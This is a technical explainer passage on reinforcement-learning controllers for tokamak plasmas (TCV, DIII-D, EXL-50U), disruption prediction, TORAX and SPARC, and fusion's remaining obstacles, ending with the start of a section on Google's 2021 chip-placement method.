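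Most of these loops use *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control. If *e* is the error, meaning the target minus the measured value, the correction is

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*

A car's cruise control can work this way. When the car slows on a hill, the proportional term adds power in proportion to the lost speed. If the car still runs slightly slow, the integral term keeps growing until the speed returns to the target. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. Engineers choose the three constants, called *gains*, partly by calculation and sometimes by hand.

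Shape is harder to control than speed because no instrument measures it directly. Software works out the plasma's boundary from magnetic sensors around the chamber by finding a physically possible distribution of current inside the plasma that fits the readings. This is called *equilibrium reconstruction*, and it takes around a millisecond. A further loop compares the estimated boundary with the target and adjusts the coil currents.

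Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that such controllers usually work well, but object to the effort they require. Engineers have to redesign and retune much of the system whenever physicists want a substantially different plasma. They also have to keep the loops from interfering with one another. The team wanted to replace these controllers with one network that takes sensor readings and targets and produces 19 voltages.

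### Turning objectives into a reward

The designers first list their targets, such as a plasma current of 150,000 amperes and a boundary that passes through 32 chosen points. The reward function converts the error on each target into a score between 0 and 1 and combines the scores.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give the formula for one common type of score. The designer chooses a "good" error, which earns full marks, and a "bad" error, which earns 0.1. For an error *x*, the score is

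*q* = 2 / (1 + 19^*s*), where *s* = (*x* − good) / (bad − good)

with a maximum of 1. The original settings for shape were 0.5 centimetres for good and 5 centimetres for bad, so an average error of 2 centimetres scores 0.55. The curve falls gradually, so the policy earns something for improving even when it is still far from the target.

A plain average of the scores would let the policy neglect one objective and make up for it elsewhere. The team therefore used combinations that give more weight to the worst score. One of these is

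Σ *wᵢqᵢ*e^(α*qᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*e^(α*qᵢ*)

where each *w* is the importance of an objective and α is a negative number. Suppose two equally important objectives score 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, but with α = −5 the combined score is about 0.33, so the policy gains most by improving the objective it is doing badly on. The simulation also stops, with a large penalty, if the plasma or the coils go outside set limits.

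A policy is free to vary whatever the reward leaves out, as with the boat in Coast Runners. When the team rewarded only the right position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. That solution is sensible if the physicists don't need an elongated plasma. According to Felici, designing the reward took some trial and error, but the team eventually found one function that worked for most cases.

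### The simulator

The policy learned in FGE, a *free-boundary* simulator, which means that it calculates where the edge of the plasma will be instead of assuming a fixed edge. FGE combines two sets of equations. Circuit equations describe how the coil voltages change the currents in the coils, the metal structure and the plasma. The other set describes the balance of forces inside the plasma,

**J** × **B** = ∇*p*

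where **J** is the current density, **B** the magnetic field and ∇*p* the pressure gradient. The magnetic force on the left holds in the pressure on the right.

The designers give FGE values for the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and how strongly its current is concentrated in the centre, instead of having it calculate how heat moves through the plasma. This keeps the simulator fast enough for training, although Tracey and colleagues report that one simulated second still takes about five hours on a single processor core. The team ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

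Training on TCV itself would have been impractical. DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) notes that the machine can hold a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset.

### A large critic and a small actor

The training algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), is an *actor-critic* method. It trains two networks together:

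- The *actor* is the policy. It takes the sensor readings and targets and chooses the voltages.
- The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow if the actor chooses certain voltages in a certain situation.

Training adjusts the critic so that its estimates fit the rewards from the simulator, and adjusts the actor towards voltages that the critic rates highly. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, so the critic's estimates cover roughly the next 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds, which is long enough for an uncorrected instability to ruin the plasma.

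Only the actor ran on the tokamak. It had to produce each output within 50 microseconds, so the team kept it small, with about 266,000 adjustable numbers and no memory of earlier readings. The critic had no such deadline, so it could be larger, with about 718,000 adjustable numbers and a *recurrent* design, which carries information from one step to the next. This let it account for things that no single set of readings reveals, such as the effect of a delay.

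The critic's memory mattered more than its size. The team tested a critic with 3.4 million adjustable numbers but no memory, and it still did worse than the recurrent one.

### Preparing for the real machine

The TCV team relied on three measures during training to prepare its policies for the machine. Unlike the developers of the racing drone Swift, it did not retrain them on results from the machine.

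Nobody knows the exact resistance, pressure or current distribution of a plasma in advance, so each simulated run used different values, drawn from ranges the team had estimated from earlier TCV experiments. The values stayed fixed during a run, and the networks did not receive them as inputs, so the policy had to work across the whole range.

The team added noise and a time delay to the simulated sensor readings. It also added a delay and a voltage offset to the simulated power supplies, and part of that offset varied from run to run.

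The team used penalties and early stops to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew FGE was inaccurate, so that it would not depend on behaviour that the real plasma lacks. They also penalised coil currents near zero, because TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The policy learned to use higher voltages when reversing a current.

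In the experiments, a traditional controller first formed the plasma and held it in place. At a set time, called the *handover*, the learned policy took over all 19 coils and commanded them 10,000 times a second, without being retuned on the tokamak.

"No retuning" applies only to each finished policy. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) said that deployment "mostly just worked", but that the team had needed several versions of the reward to achieve stability and had to upgrade the simulator.

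### The experiments

The basic test covered the main stages of an ordinary experiment. The policy took control 87 milliseconds after the start, raised the current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, increased the elongation from 1.24 to 1.44 and moved the plasma 10 centimetres vertically. It then detached the plasma from the wall by creating an *X-point*, where the boundary crosses itself and particles escape along "legs" to a chosen part of the chamber. Finally, it returned the plasma to its starting shape and reduced the current for a safe shutdown.

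Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for a current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of the target and a shape within 2 centimetres. The actual root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 centimetres. A root-mean-square is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors.

The team then tried four configurations that physicists study:

| Configuration | Current error | Shape error | Other result |
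|---|---|---|---|
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm | Elongation error of 0.018 |
| Shape similar to the one proposed for ITER | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm | Kept control during extra heating |
| Negative triangularity | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm | Triangularity error of 0.070 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm | X-point error of 3.7 cm |

ITER is a large international tokamak under construction in France. Most tokamak plasmas have a D-shaped cross-section with the flat side facing the centre of the ring. A plasma with *negative triangularity* has the D reversed, which can give good confinement without the steep pressure drop at the edge that often accompanies good confinement. A *snowflake* has two X-points close together, which spreads the escaping particles over more of the wall. The policy reduced the distance between the two X-points from 34 centimetres to 6.6 centimetres.

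All four configurations met the aims for current and shape. The snowflake's X-points were positioned less accurately, with an error of 3.7 centimetres, which is large compared with their final separation of 6.6 centimetres. The errors depend on an equilibrium reconstruction made after each experiment, which typically agrees with camera images to within about a centimetre, so differences of a few millimetres between shape errors mean little.

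The team reports few repeat experiments. It did run the ITER-like experiment once without the extra heating, and the policy performed similarly over the period covered by both runs.

The most unusual test was of "droplets", two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. According to DeepMind, nobody had stabilised them on TCV before. The policy held them for the full 200 milliseconds of the test while increasing the current in both. Degrave and colleagues write, "It is probably possible that existing approaches could stabilize such droplets." They argue that this would have taken a great deal of work on feedforward currents, real-time estimates and gains, whereas they only had to change the starting conditions and the reward.

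### What the experiments left open

The 2022 experiments did not show that the learned policy controlled a plasma better than a well-tuned conventional controller. Degrave and colleagues compared their results with targets they had set themselves, and did not run both controllers on the same tasks. They mainly claimed that the new method takes less design effort, which is plausible because they produced many shapes with small changes to the reward. But they did not measure the engineering hours saved, and building the simulator and the training system took a lot of expert work.

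The experiments did not produce fusion power. The reward covered only current, position and shape, and the policy couldn't have learned to maximise power in a simulator that leaves out the movement of heat. The experiments also did not show long operation, since TCV's plasmas last at most three seconds. The policies were not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which control of the plasma is suddenly lost. Degrave and colleagues recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system on machines that can't tolerate disruptions.

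A learned policy is also harder to adjust. When engineers alter a gain in a PID controller, they usually know which aspect of its behaviour will change. Felici calls the trained network a "black-box agent", and changing its behaviour generally requires changing the reward and retraining.

### The 2023 follow-up

Tracey and colleagues, including many of the original team, wrote that RL still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional control, and that these had limited its use. They worked to improve accuracy and to reduce persistent errors and training time.

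The reward was then made stricter to improve accuracy. The original reward gave full marks for any shape error below 0.5 centimetres, so reducing the error further earned nothing more. The new one gave full marks only for an error of zero, 0.71 for an error of 0.5 centimetres and 0.1 for an error of 2.5 centimetres. In simulations of a simple task, holding a plasma steady, the change cut the average shape error by 65 per cent, from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

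The real machine gave a different result. The team tested three policies on this task, with one experiment on TCV for each:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but gave a larger error on TCV. Each reward was tested in only one experiment, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.86 could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggested that the real plasma's resistance was close to the limit of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy performed less well under this condition. They concluded that reducing the simulated error further would help little on this task until they had reduced the differences between the simulator and the machine.

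The snowflake was harder. A policy trained with the strict reward from the start usually failed to bring the second X-point into place, because it earned too little reward along the way to learn how. Training with the lenient reward first and then the strict one worked much better. On TCV, the new policy reduced the X-point error from 3.66 to 1.74 centimetres, although its error in simulation was only 0.27. It then lost the plasma to the vertical instability 0.58 seconds after the handover, so the 1.74 figure covers only the time before that.

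The actor made persistent errors because it had no memory. PID control removes a small, constant error by adding it up over time, but a network that receives only the latest readings can't do this. The team calculated the average error in the plasma current since the start and gave it to the network as an extra input, which greatly reduced the persistent error in simulation. Even so, in his talk later that year, Tracey said one disadvantage of RL is that it isn't certain to remove such errors when something disturbs the plasma.

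In the basic test, the policy has to learn to create an X-point about halfway through the simulated experiment, and the simulator was so slow that it could take hours to reach each new attempt. To save time, the team started some copies of the simulator partway through the experiment, so the policy could practise the later stages from the start of training. It came close to the maximum reward in about 10 hours instead of 40.

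The follow-up also showed how narrow each policy was. Without further training, an existing policy scored 97 out of 100 in simulation when the target position moved by 2 centimetres, but only 34 when it moved by 20 centimetres. Retraining it for the 20-centimetre move seemed to work worse than training a new policy from scratch.

### Magnetic control on other tokamaks

A separate group, led by the company Next Step Fusion, has since shown that the approach can work on DIII-D, a medium-sized tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first such experiments on that machine. The group used a different simulator and actor-critic algorithm. Its policies read the magnetic sensors directly and commanded 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second.

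The group's first policies had problems when the plasma was hotter than most plasmas in training. In one experiment, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. DIII-D's separate fast controller for vertical position stayed on for most of that experiment. When the operators switched it off, the policy kept control until the end.

For a second set of policies, the group changed how the simulator treated temperature and density, and the effect of heating largely disappeared. One of these policies usually kept the average shape error below 1.2 centimetres. The height of the X-point was often wrong by about 4 centimetres, which the group attributes to differences between the simulated and real plasmas. Subbotin and colleagues didn't compare these errors with those of DIII-D's usual controller, so their results don't show which controller is better.

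Two papers from August 2026 do make that comparison, on EXL-50U, a tokamak belonging to the Chinese company ENN. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, used RL to control the plasma's current and its horizontal position for up to 650 milliseconds. They compared one RL experiment with one PID experiment:

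| | PID | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in horizontal position | 1.6 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Average error in current | 5.8 kA | 5.9 kA |
| Variation in current (standard deviation) | 4.5 kA | 7.4 kA |

The RL policy controlled position better and current slightly worse, but one pair of experiments is weak evidence. The network was too slow to control the vertical instability, so a PID loop did that in both experiments. The policy also could not fully sustain plasmas with an X-point, because its simplified simulator assumed that the plasma moves without changing shape. The simplification made training fast, at 30 to 40 minutes on a single graphics card.

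In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (RL) to control the plasma's vertical position. In a simulated test, the RL policy settled faster than a PID controller and used about a third less voltage, but accumulated roughly twice as much total error. When the team added an integral term like the one in PID, the policy's total error fell to less than half of PID's, and it still used about 15 per cent less voltage than PID.

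RL then controlled the vertical position in more than ten real experiments. In the seven the team analysed in detail, it was about as accurate as PID, with typical errors of 1 to 5 millimetres, and needed less effort from the coils. This is better evidence than the single pair in Guo's paper. Still, it compares RL only with EXL-50U's own PID controller, under which some plasmas with an X-point oscillate by about 5 centimetres. A better conventional controller might match or beat RL.

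Conventional methods are also improving. *First experimental demonstration of plasma shape control in a tokamak through model predictive control* (2025), a conference paper cited in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), concerns a method that repeatedly uses a model of the plasma to plan the next few control actions. Researchers are adding neural networks to existing control systems. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a test on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade in which networks supplied combinations of coil currents for adjusting the plasma's shape.

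RL has not replaced the usual controllers. According to Xing and colleagues, PID and similar methods remain the standard for vertical control on most tokamaks, including DIII-D and TCV itself.

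## Plasma instabilities and the step towards power plants

News reports that AI has "stabilised" a fusion plasma can refer to several different problems. The TCV policies held the plasma's shape and position, but a plasma with exactly the right shape can still develop internal instabilities that can destroy it.

### Tearing modes and disruptions

In a healthy tokamak plasma, the magnetic field lines lie on nested surfaces, like the rings of a tree trunk bent into a circle. Particles mostly follow the lines, so heat moves slowly from one surface to the next. The *safety factor*, *q*, is the number of times a line goes round the tokamak the long way for each time it goes round the short way. Where *q* is a simple ratio such as 2, each line meets itself after a few turns, and a small disturbance can build up.

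A *tearing mode* is an instability that starts on one of these surfaces. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, field lines can break and reconnect into separate loops called *magnetic islands*, which let heat leak out. In the classical theory, an island grows if the number

Δ′ = [(1/ψ) dψ/d*x*], taken from just inside the surface to just outside it

is positive. Here ψ is the magnetic flux and *x* is the distance from the surface, so Δ′ measures how abruptly the slope of ψ changes there. Islands can also grow when Δ′ is negative if another disturbance gives them a start. As Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, working out whether a plasma is stable takes simulations that are far too slow to use during an experiment.

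Tearing modes are the leading cause of disruptions, in which the whole plasma is suddenly lost. *Tokamak disruption prediction using different machine learning techniques* (2020) warns that their heat and mechanical stress could do catastrophic damage in a reactor-sized machine. ITER can allow only 1 per cent of its experiments to end in a disruption, according to *Disruption Prediction in Fusion Devices through Feature Extraction and Logistic Regression* (2023).

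Operators already have ways to shrink an island after it appears, but in the conditions planned for ITER, the plasma often disrupts before these methods work. ITER's standard plan has a low *q* of about 3 near the plasma's edge, which puts the *q* = 2 surface close to the wall. The plasma also rotates slowly, so an island there can easily lock to the wall. Seo's team therefore wanted to stop islands from forming.

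### A controller trained on past experiments

The team worked on DIII-D, the San Diego tokamak, and used two neural networks. The first takes the state of the plasma and the planned control settings and estimates how likely tearing is 25 milliseconds later, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the researchers call "tearability". They trained it on recordings of past *discharges*, or runs of the machine, which they had labelled as stable or tearing according to a magnetic sensor.

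The second network is the controller. It receives five measurements, including temperature, density and pressure, at 33 points between the plasma's centre and its edge. It chooses two things:

- the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma
- the *triangularity* of the upper half of the plasma, meaning how strongly D-shaped it is

DIII-D's existing software then calculates the coil currents and the power of each of the eight beams. The controller therefore set targets for conventional controllers, whereas Degrave and colleagues' policy replaced them.

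In each training step, the controller received a plasma state from DIII-D's records and chose its two settings. The first network then predicted the result, and the controller earned a reward, *R*:

- *R* = β_N if *T* < *k*
- *R* = *k* − *T* otherwise

β_N is a standard measure of plasma pressure, *T* is the tearability and *k* is a limit that the researchers choose. Higher pressure means more fusion, so the controller earns more by raising it, but only while the predicted risk stays below *k*. Suppose *k* is 0.5. A pressure of 2.3 with a risk of 0.45 earns 2.3. If the controller pushes the pressure to 2.5 and the risk rises to 0.55, it earns −0.05. The drop is so steep that the controller learns to put safety first.

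### Six discharges

Seo and colleagues describe four discharges under the trained controller and two under conventional control for comparison:

| Discharge | Control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β_N target of 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, β_N target of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| 193277 | Trained, *k* = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
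| 193280 | Trained, *k* = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| 193281 | Trained, *k* = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, at higher estimated risk |
| 193282 | Trained, with extra radio-frequency heating | Lost plasma current for an unrelated reason, later disrupted |

Discharge 193280 is the main success. It avoided the disruption of 193273 and achieved a higher pressure over time than the cautious 193266.

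The most cautious controller failed because of a limit that the researchers had left out of its training. The control system does not let beam power fall below a set minimum, because below that level the plasma might drop out of *H-mode*, a state in which it holds its heat well. In discharge 193277, the network predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the controller could not reduce the power because it was already at the minimum.

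Two successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Without attempt 193282, where the loss of current was unrelated to the controller, the result is two successes in three attempts, and the range is 9 to 99 per cent. Each value of *k* also had only one clean trial.

Seo and colleagues point out that all but one of the session's earlier discharges disrupted. Comparing them with the later discharges favours the trained controller, because tearing began in some of the earlier ones before the controller had taken over, while all the later ones had lasted long enough for the controller to start.

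They also argue that one discharge provides more evidence than an ordinary experiment with fixed settings because it contains many control decisions. This is a good argument about how the controller behaves, since the recordings show it repeatedly adjusting the plasma to stay below the limit. It is weaker evidence of how often plasmas disrupt, because all the decisions in a discharge concern the same plasma and can be affected by the same chance conditions.

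The risk estimates are also less independent than they look. In a test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the controller reduced the tearability in 98.6 per cent of the unstable ones, but the network that predicted those reductions had also trained the controller. If the network underestimates the risk in some states, the controller may have learned to steer plasmas into them. Two real plasmas survived under the controller, which is better evidence than the predicted reductions.

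The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. In discharge 193273 the conventional controller aimed to hold a fixed pressure and took no account of the risk of tearing. A tougher comparison would be a simple rule that cuts beam power when the risk gets too high. An earlier DIII-D experiment had used such a rule, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may seem similar on pressure alone. They argue that theirs are better because expected fusion performance is proportional to β_N/*q*², where *q* is measured near the edge. They lowered *q* from 4 to 3, which raises that ratio by 78 per cent at the same pressure but also makes tearing more likely. That is a real advantage, but the two experiments were years apart and under different conditions.

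Even deciding whether a plasma developed a tearing mode can take some judgement. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) reports another machine-learning test on DIII-D. It identifies tearing modes in three discharges and none in a fourth. One of the three caused only a minor loss of pressure, and another began just before the planned shutdown.

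Seo's team calls its work a proof of concept. The work shows that a trained network can manage the risk of tearing on a real tokamak, but not yet that the network reduces disruptions by any particular amount.

### Equations or recordings

The TCV policy learned from a simulator based on the laws of physics, while the DIII-D controller learned from recorded experiments. A physics simulator can cover plasmas that nobody has made, so the TCV team could prepare for two separate plasmas in one chamber. But it reproduces only the effects its equations describe, so TCV's simulator couldn't have been used to train a policy to avoid tearing.

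Recordings include the effects of everything that happened in the machine, whether or not anyone understands it. They provide much less information about conditions the machine has never been in. A network can also learn a pattern that reflects how people ran the machine. If operators had usually paired high beam power with one plasma shape, for example, the network would have little evidence about which of the two caused the tearing. Seo and colleagues checked that their controlled plasmas fell within the range of the training data, which makes the predictions more believable on DIII-D but doesn't help with a different tokamak.

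### Predicting disruptions on a new machine

A new tokamak has no recordings to train a network on, and its operators can't safely collect hundreds of disruptions. A network trained on another machine may fail because the new tokamak differs in size, magnetic field and sensors, so the same reading can mean something different.

Researchers usually test for this by treating an existing tokamak as if it were new. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) used an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct sensor readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar readings less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error can serve as a warning. With a suitable error threshold, a network trained on one machine could distinguish the build-up to a disruption from normal operation on a second machine, starting with that machine's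 first discharge. The method then retrains the network as new data arrive.

The result of such a test depends on which machine is treated as new. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) compared disruptions on three tokamaks and found that many of those on Alcator C-Mod, a compact machine at MIT, looked different from those on DIII-D and China's EAST. The study therefore used C-Mod as the new machine to make the test harder. A predictor tested only by transferring it between DIII-D and EAST might look more general than it is.

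According to *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026), accurately predicting disruptions on a new machine without any disruption data from it is still a frontier of research. The paper proposes supplementing real recordings with artificial sensor data. It also describes learning from a machine's early, low-performance discharges to predict what will happen at high performance. This fits how operators start up a new tokamak, although the first high-performance discharges would still fall outside the data.

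The required accuracy is very high. In a recent high-performance campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, about 20 per cent of one type of experiment ended in a disruption at a plasma current of 3 million amperes, and about 50 per cent did at 3.5 million. To meet ITER's limit of 1 per cent, a machine would have to prevent 19 out of 20 disruptions at the lower rate and 49 out of 50 at the higher one.

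### Planning a safe shutdown

Most of the JET disruptions happened while operators were shutting the plasma down, according to Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*. A shutdown reduces the current and the stored energy, but doing it too quickly can itself cause a disruption. One danger is the density limit, which physicists track with the *Greenwald fraction*:

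*f* = *n*π*a*² / *I*

Here *n* is the density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, *a* is half the plasma's width in metres and *I* is the current in millions of amperes. The plasma is in danger when *f* gets close to 1. If the current halves before any particles have escaped, *f* doubles.

Wang's team built a simulator that combined simple physics with neural networks, using only 311 past TCV shutdowns. The researchers had just five further recordings from the high-performance conditions they cared about, all of incomplete shutdowns. They then used RL in the simulator to plan a shutdown that would stay within several limits even if the plasma behaved somewhat differently from the prediction. They entered the plan into TCV's ordinary control system by hand, so no trained policy made decisions during the discharge. The team considers this approach easier to adopt on machines where safety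 is critical, since people can inspect the plan first.

The experiment took nine discharges, two of them spent fixing an old software problem. One early plan failed because small errors in the plasma's distance from the wall made the plasma vertically unstable. The team added such errors to the simulator, and the next five discharges all shut down successfully, ending at low current and energy. For the last two, the researchers raised the starting current from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes and predicted the result beforehand. They had no shutdown data for that higher current at these pressures and densities.

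The plasma had significantly less energy left when it ended than in earlier shutdowns. The improvement in current was significant only when the researchers excluded the two debugging discharges. They urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's behaviour drifts over time. A 20 per cent step on one machine is also much smaller than a move to a new machine. But SPARC and ITER will raise their currents gradually, so their operators could use the same cycle of predicting, testing and retraining.

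### TORAX and SPARC in late 2026

SPARC is a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an MIT spinout, is building in Massachusetts. CFS wants it to be the first magnetic fusion machine to produce more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) announced a partnership with CFS in October 2025. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reported that the two had already been working together for about four years.

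The partnership relies on TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator. It calculates how heat, particles and electric current move through the core of the plasma (Citrin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2024, *TORAX*). The 2022 simulator left out heat and particle movement. TORAX is also *differentiable*, meaning it can calculate how a small change in each setting would change the result. An optimiser can use this to improve a plan instead of trying settings at random.

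TORAX's results agree with those of an older program, RAPTOR. This is evidence that TORAX solves its equations correctly, but both programs could still be wrong about a machine nobody has run. DeepMind plans to check TORAX against data from past tokamak experiments. *TokaGrad* (2026) compared TORAX with its own simulator only on plasmas outside H-mode, because TORAX lacked that simulator's treatment of how a plasma enters H-mode.

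Google DeepMind says that TORAX has become a "linchpin" of CFS's daily work, and a CFS manager says it saved his team countless hours. Both companies have an interest in praising it, since Google has invested in CFS and agreed to buy power from it. Still, TORAX, a simulator for planning experiments, is the clearest case of regular use to come out of DeepMind's fusion work. Using a trained policy to control SPARC in real time was still a research project when the companies announced their partnership. They were studying whether RL could learn to move the plasma's exhaust heat around the wall so that it doesn't concentrate in one place.

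SPARC was not yet running in late August 2026. In January, CFS planned to install all 18 main magnets by the end of the summer and reach net energy in 2027, according to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*. At the end of July, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said SPARC was about 80 per cent complete but gave no update on the completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later, CFS had tested 13 of the magnets and expected to start operating "in coming months", according to the company's own *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The magnet installation had therefore probably fallen behind schedule.

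*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) states that most machine-learning controllers on existing tokamaks have been "stand-alone demonstrations", and describes PACMAN, a shared system meant to change this. PACMAN checks the sensor data, runs a trained model and passes the model's commands to DIII-D's existing software. A controller doesn't run if an essential measurement is missing. Researchers have used PACMAN for five kinds of experiment, including one in which a network predicts tearing and hand-written rules determine the response. The system makes such experiments easier to repeat, but no tokamak is known to rely on a trained policy for everyday operation.

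### What control can't solve

Even a controller that prevented every disruption would leave several obstacles to fusion power. The most familiar is net energy. Physicists measure it with

*Q* = fusion power / external heating power

At *Q* = 1 the plasma releases as much fusion power as the heating puts in, but a plant would still use more electricity than it generated. Suppose it heats the plasma with 50 megawatts and turns 40 per cent of all the resulting heat into electricity. The heating and the fusion power together supply 100 megawatts of heat, which yields 40 megawatts of electricity, less than the heating alone uses. At *Q* = 10, ITER's goal, the same heating would yield 220 megawatts of electricity, though the plant would also have to run its magnets, pumps and cooling.

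Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnetic confinement, has passed *Q* = 1 so far. Shankland reports that CFS designed SPARC to exceed a *Q* of 10. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says that its planned power plant, ARC, would turn about 1,100 megawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity, and that the company needs data from SPARC to settle some of the physics.

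Materials are a second obstacle. Control can spread the exhaust heat over more of the wall, but it can't change how much heat the wall can take. Most planned reactors would fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fast neutrons carry away about four-fifths of the energy this releases, and they pass straight through the magnetic field because they have no electric charge. Over the years they weaken the surrounding structure and make it radioactive.

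The supply of tritium fuel is a third problem. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, and almost none occurs in nature. A plant with ARC's fusion power would consume about 60 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, while estimates of the world's civilian stock are usually a few tens of kilograms. Plants will therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it, but nobody has yet done this at the scale a power plant needs.

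Building the machines is also slow. In 2023 ITER's engineers had to take out a section they had already installed, after finding misshapen joints and cracked cooling pipes. They put the seventh of nine sections in place in November 2026, as CHIP.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reported. ITER should begin research in 2034 and use deuterium and tritium from 2039, and it will never generate electricity.

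## Chip layout: Google's 2021 method and its claims

A program that lays out a computer chip can try thousands of layouts to find one good one, while a jet or plasma controller has to react within milliseconds. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google program that learned to do part of this layout work through reinforcement learning.

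A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Each block contains two main kinds of component. *Standard cells* are tiny circuits that do simple logical operations, such as outputting a 1 only when both inputs are 1. *Macros* are large, pre-designed components, usually memory. Designers can move or flip a macro but can't change its contents. Macros can be thousands or even millions of times larger than standard cells, according to *Superhuman floorplans for microchips* (Kahng, 2021), a commentary on Google's paper that Kahng later retracted. SemiWiki reported that one Broadcom block had 623 macros among 6.6 million components.

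A *netlist* is the list of a block's components and the connections between them. Each connection is a *net*, which can join two or more components. *Floorplanning*, or macro placement, means deciding where in the block the macros go. Software then fits the standard cells into the remaining space and works out routes for the wires. Designers want:

- short wires
- low congestion, so that no area needs more wires than it has room for
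- good timing, so that signals arrive before the chip's clock ticks
- low power use
- a small area

These aims can conflict. Packing macros tightly shortens some wires, for example, but can leave too little room for others.

Trying every arrangement is impossible. With 100 macros and a grid of 30 by 30 positions, a typical size in Google's experiments, there are about 10²⁹³ ways to give each macro its own position. Macro placement is also *NP-hard*, as Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) note in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the best arrangement in a reasonable time for every large block. The number of arrangements alone doesn't make a problem hard, since a computer can instantly alphabetise a list of 1,000 names, which has over 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible orders.

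### Estimating the length of the wires

The exact length of the wires is unknown until software has routed them, so placement programs use an estimate called *half-perimeter wirelength* (HPWL). It is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins in a net. A pin is a point where a wire connects to a component.

HPWL = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

Suppose a net joins pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4). Its HPWL is (3 − 0) + (4 − 0) = 7. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, and here they can match that length by meeting at (1,1), which takes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 units.

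If a designer moves the third pin from (1,4) to (1,2), the HPWL falls to 3 + 2 = 5. Moving the second pin from (3,1) to (3,2) then leaves the HPWL at 5, because the rectangle stays the same. In a real block, moving one macro moves all its pins, so it can shorten some nets and lengthen others.

With four or more pins, even the best route can be longer than the HPWL. Google's program therefore multiplied each net's estimate by a factor that grew with the number of components. Its formula also added 1 to both the width and the height, so the estimates in this example would be 9 and 7 instead of 7 and 5. The extra 2 is the same wherever the pins go, so it doesn't affect which layout is best.

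### Floorplanning before 2021

Engineers did most floorplanning by hand, with help from software. They talked to the circuit's designers about how data would flow through it, and rarely moved the macros once they had fixed them, according to *RTL-MP* (Kahng, Varadarajan and Wang, 2022). They often grouped memories by function and lined them up around the edge of the block, according to *Hier-RTLMP* (Kahng, Varadarajan and Wang, 2023). This left the middle free for standard cells but worked less well as the number of macros grew. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that engineers could wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate a layout before improving it and trying again, and that this cycle went on for months.

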